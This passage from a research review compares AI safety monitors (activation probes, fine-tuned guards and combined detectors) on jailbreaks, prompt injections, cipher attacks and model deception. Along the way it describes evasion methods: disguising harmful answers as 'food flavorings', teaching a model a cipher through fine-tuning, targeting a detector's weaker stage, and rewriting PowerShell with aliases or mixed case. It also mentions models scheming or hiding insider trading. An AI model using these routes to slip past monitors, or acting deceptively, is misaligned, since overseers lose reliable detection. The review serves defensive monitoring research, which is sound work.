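The test combines familiar disguises, held-out disguises and human attacks into a single score, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. Suppose 2,000 of the 6,500 harmful prompts used only familiar disguises. If full training caught an additional 6% of those but missed an additional 2% of the rest, it would catch 120 more familiar attacks and 90 fewer unfamiliar ones. The fully trained model would then score slightly higher overall, as it did in the test, despite being worse at catching unfamiliar attacks.

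The test included human attacks only if an earlier fine-tuned classifier judged Claude's reply harmful, so it omits attacks that disguised the reply well enough to fool that classifier. The attackers also had no access to the new detectors. Once people try to defeat them, a probe might be easier to beat than a separate guard, partly because it sits inside the model under attack. Every harmful prompt concerned biology, so the test did not cover new categories of harm.

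The study compares ways of training a new monitor. It doesn't measure erosion, because the researchers trained each detector once and had no earlier deployed version to compare it with. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* has the same limit. In it, Sharma and colleagues report that Claude refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts with fine-tuned classifiers and 14% without any. This is good evidence that fine-tuned guards can catch attacks missing from their training data, but it doesn't show how a second round of training would affect them.

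### Separating model size from frozen features

Probes and partly trained detectors read the features of a large model, while most of the fully trained classifiers they compete with are small. Size alone could give the frozen features their advantage. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much it helps by training probes on 20 models of different sizes. They defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC and found that, with plenty of labelled examples, it follows

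E(N) = A N^(−α)

where N is the number of weights in the probed model, in billions. For probes that judge whether a statement is true, on the Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. Each doubling of the model's size cut the error by about 14%. By this formula, a probe on a model 50 times as large has only about 42% of the error, with the features frozen in both cases. The same kind of law held for jailbreaks and prompt injection, with different constants.

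Probes on larger models also needed fewer labeled examples. The probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, and the probe on the largest needed 240. This could help when a new attack appears and the developer has few examples of it, although Wu and Wei tested on prompts from the same datasets they trained on.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built detectors for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and fully fine-tuned separate models with 1 to 12 billion weights on the same synthetic prompts, then tested them all on six unfamiliar datasets. The probes did better than the fine-tuned 1-billion and 12-billion models, but the 8-billion model had a slightly higher AUROC. At a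 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

Oddly, the 12-billion-parameter model generalised worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. McKenzie and colleagues suspect poorly chosen training settings, and fine-tuned models also varied a lot between runs. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of freezing from the effects of model size and training quality.

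Comparing training methods on the same model avoids differences in size. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* made this comparison on an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which reads it from left to right. Each had 400 million weights. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. Both training methods used a new classification head.

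| Classifier | Aegis 2.0 (training source) | WildJailbreak (synthetic attacks) | ToxicChat (real prompts) | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% |
| Prompted 8-billion model, no training | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |

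Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on every unfamiliar set, which again isn't what we would expect if retraining simply distorted the features. But LoRA changes features too, and these runs were done before the learning rates were tuned. That tuning closed the encoder's gap on familiar prompts, so LoRA might catch up on unfamiliar ones too.

The prompted model in the last row is about twenty times larger than the trained classifiers and had no safety training for the study. It did worse than every trained classifier on familiar prompts but better than all of them on synthetic attacks. Different thresholds wouldn't close that gap for the classifiers in the table, because they also ranked unfamiliar prompts less accurately than the larger model did. The gap doesn't mean that training eroded the small models' ability to detect unfamiliar attacks, because they did little better than guessing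 before training.

### Attacks from people the classifiers had never seen

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a cleaner set of human attacks, about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. They compared a single linear probe across all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned guard models, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of that size. They set all three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

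The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller guard and nearly as few as Haiku. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, so some useful information may lie in layers that a single-layer probe doesn't read.

However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other detectors did, even though their false-positive rates on WildChat matched. Those requests are the borderline cases for a monitor meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and setting thresholds to match false-positive rates on them instead might change the ranking. The contrast between frozen and retrained detectors is also slightly weaker because the frozen probe was trained on labels from a guard that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, although labels from the original data worked about as well.

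Anthropic also had people attack each complete system. The first used separate classifiers for prompts and replies. Attackers defeated it by having Claude disguise its answers, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The second used an exchange classifier, which reads a reply together with the prompt that produced it. The third added a guard model that needed less compute and screened traffic first. The fourth used the probe for that screening and combined its score with a guard's.

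| System | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two guard models in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and guard combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

A vulnerability counted as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. These attacks targeted the monitors themselves, unlike those in the study of low-compute detectors, but the counts of serious vulnerabilities are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a roughly 12% chance of producing one or none. Anthropic also changed the underlying models, the questions and the rewards between systems, so the table can't isolate the effect of frozen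 features.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used their ordinary prompt classifier as the exchange classifier, without training it specially for the new task. They responded to a new kind of attack by giving the monitor more context instead of retraining it on examples. This kind of change can't distort the monitor's features, though the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the first system.

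### Google's probes for Gemini

The experiments by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how badly a probe can fail even when its features never change. The middle columns give the share of requests for help with cyber-attacks that each detector missed:

| Detector | Short attacks | Attacks in long prompts | Existing jailbreaks | Attacks disguised by Gemini | Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged |
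|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The rolling version takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens, so the rest of a long prompt doesn't dilute the score of a short attack. Without training on long prompts, it missed 3% of the attacks in them. Making better use of the same frozen activations gave most of the benefit of extra training data without a 22-fold increase in training cost.

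The second and third rows come close to a before-and-after test, with long prompts as the newly known threat. Adding long prompts to the training data nearly eliminated misses on them. The probe missed slightly more existing jailbreaks and clearly fewer attacks disguised by Gemini, the two kinds of attack that remained unknown. False alarms on ordinary short prompts also rose, from 0.3% to 0.6%, so a looser threshold may explain some of the improvement. It can't explain the extra missed jailbreaks, but that increase is under one percentage point and comes from a single chosen probe of each kind.

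The language-model detectors in Google's comparison are prompted versions of Gemini, not fine-tuned guards, so the comparison doesn't show whether retraining one would have helped or hurt. A small frozen-feature classifier isn't always the better choice. When Peng and colleagues adapted monitors to a few examples of new jailbreaks, a fine-tuned guard beat a classifier trained on embeddings.

### Two-stage and combined detectors

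In the simplest two-stage design, a cheap detector screens every prompt and an expensive one decides about those that look suspicious. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per prompt and a fraction f of harmless prompts reaches the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + f c₂

By Anthropic's illustrative figures, a moving-average probe that sends 4% of harmless prompts to the large classifier uses 0.1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.1% as much compute as running that classifier on everything. A one-layer detector uses 4.25% before it sends any prompts on. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the one-layer detector was generally the better first stage, but the probe was better when the compute budget was below 5%. Either could cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss in performance on the test.

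The two-stage system sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone, even though the weaker probe decided which prompts reached the classifier. This can happen when the two make different mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and the probe sends it 10% of harmless prompts and 99% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, the combined system wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless prompts. The developer can then lower the classifier's threshold until the false-positive rate returns to 1%, and the system will catch more attacks than before. If the probe instead sends on every harmless prompt that the classifier wrongly flags, the false-positive rate stays at 1% and the developer has no room to lower the threshold.

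Averaging the detectors' scores also takes advantage of differences in their mistakes. On their red-team exchanges, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe's ranking of attacks differed more from the Haiku guard's than the two guards' rankings differed from each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku guard's caught more attacks than averaging the two guards' scores. They chose the weights on the test data, which somewhat inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well. McKenzie and colleagues also improved on their probe by combining it with fine-tuned models that, on their own, did worse than the probe.

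Anthropic's final system uses both designs. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the guard, and the final score for those exchanges was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the guard's. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Google's combination of a probe and Gemini uses two thresholds, so the probe alone can flag the clearest attacks and pass clearly harmless prompts.

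### Adapting one part and leaving the other alone

A detector that combines a guard and a probe could lose less of its ability to catch unknown threats if the developer retrains the guard on new attacks but leaves the probe unchanged. How much this helps depends on how the system combines their decisions.

In a hypothetical case, the probe and the guard each catch 80% of unknown threats, and retraining the guard reduces its catch rate to 60%. In this example, their misses are unrelated and retraining doesn't change the combined false-positive rate.

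| How the system decides | Caught before | Caught after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Flag only if both detect it | 64% | 48% | 16 points |
| Flag if either detects it | 96% | 92% | 4 points |

When either detector can raise a flag, the system loses only the threats that the retrained guard newly misses and the probe also misses. Here the guard newly misses 20% of threats and the probe misses 20% of those, so the loss is 4 points. The loss could range from zero, if the probe caught all the threats the guard newly misses, to 20 points, if it caught none of them. The drawback is that both detectors need stricter thresholds.

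The simple two-stage design gives much less protection. The unchanged probe can pass a suspicious prompt to the retrained guard, but the guard can still clear it. If only the first stage is retrained, an attack that it no longer flags never reaches the unchanged guard. Averaging the two scores gives intermediate protection. With equal weights, a fall of 0.8 in the guard's score lowers the combined score by 0.4, which may take it below the threshold. Google's upper threshold would let an unchanged probe override a retrained Gemini guard, but only when the probe's score is very high.

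Probes and guards make different mistakes on attacks in general, but this was measured before the detectors were updated for known threats. A retrained guard might start to miss threats that the probe also often misses. Training both on the same synthetic prompts makes them more likely to miss the same threats. Attackers can also look for prompts that get past both at once, or concentrate on the weaker first stage.

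A developer also cannot leave a probe unchanged indefinitely. Wu and Wei point out that each new language model needs its own probe, because the activations differ. A separate guard, by contrast, can stay in service when the protected model changes. If the developer adds every recent attack to the training data whenever they retrain the probe, it will have adapted to the same known threats as the guard.

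## Tests on attacks and misbehaviour left out of training

Anthropic's study of low-compute jailbreak detectors combined familiar and unfamiliar attacks in a single score. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, separated them with leave-one-dataset-out testing. This method trains a detector on all but one of many datasets and tests it on the one left out, repeating the process until every dataset has been left out once.

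### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Just under half were malicious, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other material that an AI agent reads. The detectors were linear probes on a language model's frozen activations at the last token of the prompt. Fomin merged two similar datasets for this test, so it had 17 rounds, one per dataset.

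For comparison, Fomin also ran ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together and splits them into fifths. Each fifth serves as the test set for a probe trained on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing.

| Model probed | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
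| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance of ranking a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Training a single layer of weights on frozen features was enough to produce this generalisation gap. The figures do not measure whether adapting the monitor to known threats weakened it against unknown ones.

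The AUROC figures may somewhat exaggerate the problem. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so they have no AUROC of their own, and Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 probes to calculate one. But a developer would run only one probe, and the 17 probes don't share a scale, with the best threshold varying widely between them. If one probe scores its malicious prompts 0.6 and another scores its harmless prompts 0.7, the pooled figure counts an error even if each probe would have separated malicious from harmless prompts perfectly.

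Accuracy on individual datasets avoids the pooling, although it depends on the threshold. Six datasets come with official test sets, which allowed Fomin to compare new prompts from a familiar dataset with prompts from a dataset the probe had never seen:

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections, half harmless) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
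| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections, mostly harmless) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context, mostly harmless) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The kind of attack explains little of this variation. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. Results on one model also poorly predicted results on another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it.

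A dataset left out of training is not necessarily an unknown kind of threat, because a similar dataset may remain. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on each had helped the probe detect requests from the other. But training on two datasets of indirect injections made the probe worse on a third, LLMail, which consists of emails containing injections. The probe was 9.9 points more accurate on LLMail when the other two were also left out. This is the closest the study comes to showing that adapting a monitor to known threats weakens it against unknown ones, although Fomin kept the threshold fixed and the false-positive rate may have changed.

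### Shortcuts that depend on the dataset

If a dataset is entirely malicious, a probe can score well in cross-validation by recognising the dataset rather than the attack. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from raw activations was right 89.1% of the time. One-sided datasets don't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

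To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a very large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature ideally stands for one concept. Fomin trained probes on these features and calculated how much of each feature's weight survived the removal of a dataset:

r_j = min_i [ w_j^(−i) / w_j ]

Here w_j is the weight of feature j when all the datasets are in training, and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 1.8 without one dataset and to 0.3 without another, its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5.

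By that definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts, and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Of the 14 shortcuts on Llama, eight were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they looked like real signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

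Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Low retention may also occur because two features carry the same information. A small change in the training data can then shift weight from one to the other without making either a poor indicator of attacks.

Seven standard remedies also failed. Weighting the prompts by dataset size or attack type lowered the average result by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing malicious and harmless prompts had almost no effect. Adversarial training, in which the detector learns features that prevent a second network from identifying the dataset, raised the average by 0.4 points but gave unstable results. The largest gain, 0.7 points, came from deleting the shortcuts on Gemma.

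The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had no measurable effect. Some individual datasets changed much more, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset apparently also carry information about attacks, so a developer can't simply remove the dataset information and keep the attack information.

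### Fine-tuned text detectors

Fomin ran two fine-tuned text detectors on the same prompts. ProtectAI's detector caught every attempt to extract a password and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but only 8% of indirect injections and no plain harmful requests. It flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's detector caught at least 96% of every kind of attack, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which makes it useless in practice. Fomin used both detectors as published instead of retraining them with datasets left out, and ProtectAI built its detector for prompt injection, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether fine-tuned detectors generalise worse than probes.

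Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, did train their own. They fine-tuned three small language models on 18 datasets and tested them on new prompts from those datasets and on nine other datasets. They also trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which considered only the words in each prompt. The false-positive rates below follow from the precision and recall they report:

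| Detector | AUROC, familiar / new datasets | Malicious prompts caught, familiar / new | Harmless prompts flagged, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.990 / 0.951 | 61.8% / 39.6% | 0.1% / 0.02% |
| BERT | 0.994 / 0.945 | 91.7% / 74.7% | 0.5% / 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 / 0.969 | 85.9% / 75.5% | 0.3% / 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 0.996 / 0.976 | 96.3% / 91.0% | 0.4% / 2.9% |

BERT's detection rate for malicious prompts was 17 percentage points lower on the new datasets than on the familiar ones, even though it flagged harmless prompts more than five times as often. The drop would be larger if the false-positive rate were held constant. BERT and DeBERTa performed almost equally on the familiar datasets, so a developer who tested only on those would have had little reason to prefer DeBERTa.

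DeBERTa's AUROC fell by 2.0 points, much less than the AUROC of Fomin's probes, but the two studies used different datasets, so the difference may have nothing to do with fine-tuning. Some detectors that Zizzo and colleagues did not train did better on the nine new datasets. ProtectAI's AUROC, for example, rose from 0.569 to 0.772. But Llama Guard 2 caught 73.3% of malicious prompts in the first test and only 49.7% in the second. Which test is harder depends on the detector, so part of any gap between a detector's two scores may come from the choice of datasets.

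### Training without any attacks

If training a detector on particular attacks makes it narrow, a developer could train it without attacks. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this for models that accept images as well as text in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. Their training data contained plainly harmful requests and ordinary questions, but no jailbreaks.

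Liang and colleagues' detector has two stages. The first is a set of linear classifiers, one for each layer of the model, trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs. Each classifier estimates the probability that an input is harmful, and these probabilities form a short list S. The second stage is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses S and then reconstructs it as Ŝ. The autoencoder was trained only on harmless inputs (320 of them), so it should reconstruct unusual lists badly. The detector flags an input if the error ‖Ŝ − S‖² is too large.

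This can work because a jailbreak that changes the model's answer may leave traces in earlier layers. On average, the layer classifiers scored jailbreaks below plainly harmful requests but above harmless inputs.

The detector's AUROC, averaged over six kinds of jailbreak, was between 0.971 and 0.984 on the three models tested. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 49% of attacks on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72% on CogVLM. It caught no attacks of one kind, MML, on any model, although its AUROC for MML was at least 0.88. MML disguises a harmful request as a puzzle that combines text and an image, and the detector rated some harmless questions that needed complicated visual reasoning as more anomalous than MML attacks.

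A shorter version of the work, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), took its harmless test inputs from a different collection, and with those the same method caught every MML attack at the same 1% rate. Changing the harmless inputs can thus move detection of an unknown attack from 0% to 100%, so it is hard to treat any single figure as a measure of how well the detector handles new threats.

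Liang and colleagues also tested adding plainly harmful requests to the training data of the second stage, the autoencoder, and penalising it for rebuilding them well. Average AUROC rose slightly on two models and fell by about a point on the third. On all three, detection of the MML attack improved by 3 to 11 points, while detection of another attack, JOOD, worsened by 2 to 9 points. Ye and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their clothing detectors, where training on examples of one anomaly improved detection of some unseen kinds and worsened detection of others.

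The shorter version includes what amounts to a before-and-after test of another detector, GradSafe. GradSafe looks at a model's gradients, the changes that training on a prompt would make to the model's weights, and compares them with the gradients from a few safe and unsafe prompts. It can run in that form or first adapt to labelled data. Liang and colleagues adapted it to ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, and tested both forms on five jailbreaks:

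| Jailbreak | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | CogVLM, before | CogVLM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| JOOD | 0.915 | 0.357 | 0.452 | 0.544 |
| HADES | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.542 | 0.984 |
| VAJM | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.973 |
| UMK | 0.966 | 0.978 | 0.875 | 0.963 |
| Average AUROC | 0.953 | 0.854 | 0.755 | 0.892 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, adaptation left GradSafe the same or slightly better at detecting four jailbreaks but worse than guessing at detecting JOOD, with an AUROC of 0.357. That AUROC also limits how many JOOD attacks the adapted version can have caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The detection rate never falls as the false-positive rate rises, so AUROC is at least 0.99 times the detection rate at 1%, and that detection rate is at most 0.357 / 0.99, or about 36%. Before adaptation it was 71.5%. GradSafe therefore lost at least 35 percentage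 points on JOOD at the same false-positive rate, which is erosion by the definition used here.

The same adaptation data raised the average on CogVLM, with a small gain on JOOD, so the effect depended on the underlying model as well as the attack. The published figures for the third model, LLaVA, are identical before and after adaptation, which is probably a copying error, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

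### Adding more kinds of known attack

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) varies the number of attack families in training. In a cipher attack, a customer uses a company's fine-tuning service to teach its model a cipher, then asks harmful questions in that cipher. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B on several ciphers and on legitimate tasks, then trained one linear probe on activations from all the copies.

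A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved detection, and each additional family helped a little more. Training on known attacks therefore helped the probe detect unknown ones here, much as training on varied outliers helped the image classifiers of Hendrycks and colleagues.

The final probe trained on four ciphers. Two replaced each letter with another, one replaced characters with number codes, and one hid a message in the first words of lines of text. It caught every harmful prompt in those ciphers. On three ciphers left out of training, the researchers compared it with two monitors that had no training for the task, a prompted Claude model and the fine-tuned model judging its own input:

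| Cipher left out | Probe | Prompted Claude | Model judging itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another letter substitution | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Message in the last words of lines | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |
| Keyed Polybius square (new family) | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

The probe did far better on the message hidden in ordinary lines and slightly worse on the other two. Its success on the new family is less impressive than it sounds because a Polybius square is also a simple substitution cipher.

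All the enciphered prompts in the test were harmful, so a probe could get a perfect score by flagging anything in cipher, without recognising harm. Such a probe might suit a company willing to block every enciphered prompt, but it would not help with harmful requests disguised in other ways. Ruling out this possibility would require testing the probe on harmless enciphered prompts.

Adding examples of known attacks doesn't always help. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals on twelve families of jailbreak. Some of these detectors compare each prompt with a bank of malicious and harmless reference prompts. The researchers replaced some of the malicious references with prompts built like one attack, keeping the bank the same size and resetting the threshold. Improving coverage of one family in this way could reduce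 coverage of others.

The new references replaced old ones, so the losses may come from removing the old references rather than adding the new ones. In the cipher study, each family was added without replacing others. A developer who can use only a fixed number of reference prompts, or fit only a limited number of examples into a guard model's prompt, would have to make the kind of swap Tehabsim and colleagues tested.

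### Deception and other misbehaviour by the model

Monitors for misbehaviour face the same problem, with fewer examples to learn from. *Telling FIBS* found that probes trained on falsehoods can sometimes detect scheming. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) describes earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained probes on honest and deceptive instructions and on role-play, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The probes did well in several of these cases but were not reliable enough to be the only defence.

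Mahadik and Skapars tried to improve transfer by restricting what a probe can learn. They prompted a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, to answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the model's activations for each character, then found the few directions along which the characters differed most. The first direction cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. They did the same for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with five characters of each kind.

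They then trained two kinds of probe on each of ten datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy. One used the full activations, and the other used only the activations' positions along the top three character directions. They tested each probe on its own dataset and on the other datasets for the same behaviour.

The restricted probes had higher AUROC on most of the unfamiliar datasets, with the largest gains where the ordinary probes had done badly. They sometimes did worse on their own training dataset, and a few transfers that already worked well got worse. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Directions built from both kinds of character also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. Results on the larger Llama 3-8B were broadly similar.

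This evidence is preliminary. The test sets held 22 to 201 examples. In the smallest, moving one positive example from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower AUROC by 9 points. Mahadik and Skapars also tried several families of deceptive characters. If they chose among them by their results on these datasets, the gains may be smaller on other data.

### An untrained baseline and an active attacker

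Leave-one-dataset-out testing has no untrained baseline to show whether training on the other datasets helped or hurt. In Fomin's study, the nearest thing to one is Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to judge whether each input was malicious. The probe read the activations of the same model. With the probe's threshold at 0.9, the two had similar false-positive rates, 4.4% for the prompted model and 3.7% for the probe:

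| Kind of prompt | Prompted Llama | Probe, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Injections through an agent's tools | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Password extraction | 31.8% | 68.7% |

A developer who replaced the prompted model with the probe would catch many more injections from unfamiliar sources, but the share of harmful requests caught would fall by 21 percentage points. The gap between results in cross-validation and on left-out datasets doesn't show either change. The prompted model is a weak baseline, because its results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test with four prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, with false-positive rates between 0.5% and 18.9%. The probe also isn't a later version of the prompted model, so its lower detection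 rate on harmful requests isn't erosion in the strict sense.

Mahadik and Skapars could have used their character directions as a better baseline, since these detected misbehaviour better than chance without any labelled examples from the ten datasets. Training a probe on one dataset and comparing it with the directions on each of the others would show whether learning one kind of deception had made detection of another worse.

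None of these studies let an attacker search for inputs that the detector misses. The people who wrote the prompts in public datasets were not trying to beat these detectors. Even the LLMail injections, which came from a contest with adaptive attackers, targeted other defences. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one, and warns that a detector with a small gap may still be easy to evade.

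Whether adaptation helps could also depend on whether an attacker is actively looking for weaknesses. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of attacks of each of ten unknown kinds. After adaptation, it misses 1% of nine kinds and 60% of the tenth. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the share missed falls from 10% to 6.9%, so the adapted monitor looks better. But an attacker who tries all ten kinds will soon find the tenth and use only that, getting through 60% of the time instead of 10%.

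## Monitors measured before and after adaptation

Few studies have tested a safety monitor before and after adaptation on threats that the adaptation left out. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) provides the clearest apparent case of a monitor getting worse at detecting such threats. It compares two related language models as detectors of malicious scripts written in PowerShell, a command language that Windows administrators use for routine work and attackers use to download and run malware.

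### A security model that missed rewritten scripts

The first model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta. The second was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, from Cisco, where Fetterman works. Cisco made it by further pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on cybersecurity text and then training it to follow instructions. The models have the same architecture and split text into the same tokens, so any difference in their verdicts must come from training.

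Fetterman paired malicious scripts with harmless ones that contained the same suspicious commands, such as `Invoke-WebRequest`, which can download a file. A model therefore couldn't tell them apart by the command alone. On 74 pairs, Llama was right 95.3% of the time and Foundation-Sec 100%.

For the next test, Fetterman took malicious scripts that the detector had already classified correctly and rewrote them without changing their behaviour. A parser and other checks confirmed that each variant was valid and kept the original's web addresses and arguments. Some variants replaced a command with a standard alias, such as `iwr` for `Invoke-WebRequest`, or called the command indirectly. Others assembled the command's name from fragments while the script ran, or changed its capitalisation, which PowerShell ignores.

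| Kind of rewrite | Variants | Missed by Llama | Missed by Foundation-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases and indirect calls | 44 | 0 | 6 |
| Commands assembled from fragments | 46 | 0 | 4 |
| Changed capital letters | 63 | 0 | 9 |

A developer who tested only ordinary scripts would have preferred Foundation-Sec without knowing that malware could get past it by writing `Invoke-Expression` as `InVoKe-ExPrEsSiOn`.

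### Evidence that survives but counts the wrong way

To find out how the models reach their verdicts, Fetterman altered the activations of chosen components and measured how much the verdict shifted. In both models, evidence of malice passes from the first layer to a few attention heads (components that gather information from earlier in the text) in layer 12. Intervening on four of these heads in Foundation-Sec removed about 81% of the average margin by which it favoured "malicious". Llama uses a similar route but involves more heads, so security training seems to have concentrated an existing detector in fewer heads instead of creating a new one.

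When Foundation-Sec misses an `iwr` script, the heads in layer 12 still carry evidence that the script is malicious. But other computation just before layer 13 reverses the effect of that evidence, so it counts towards "harmless". In Llama, the signal at the same point still favours "malicious". The failure partly resembles feature distortion, because a useful feature survives training but the rest of the network no longer uses it correctly on unfamiliar inputs.

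Fetterman also blanked out the name of each suspicious command and measured how the model's score changed. Removing `Invoke-WebRequest` lowered Llama's score for "malicious" by 1.60 on average but raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13, so the name had counted toward a malicious verdict in Llama and against one in Foundation-Sec.

A developer can run this check on ordinary scripts, before anyone has written an evasive variant. It correctly identified `Invoke-WebRequest` as a command to investigate. But 13 of the 19 misses involved `Invoke-Expression` or its alias `IEX`, for which the check found no comparable reversal. The check can therefore suggest which commands to investigate first, but it can't show that the others are safe.

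### A new prompt moved the misses elsewhere

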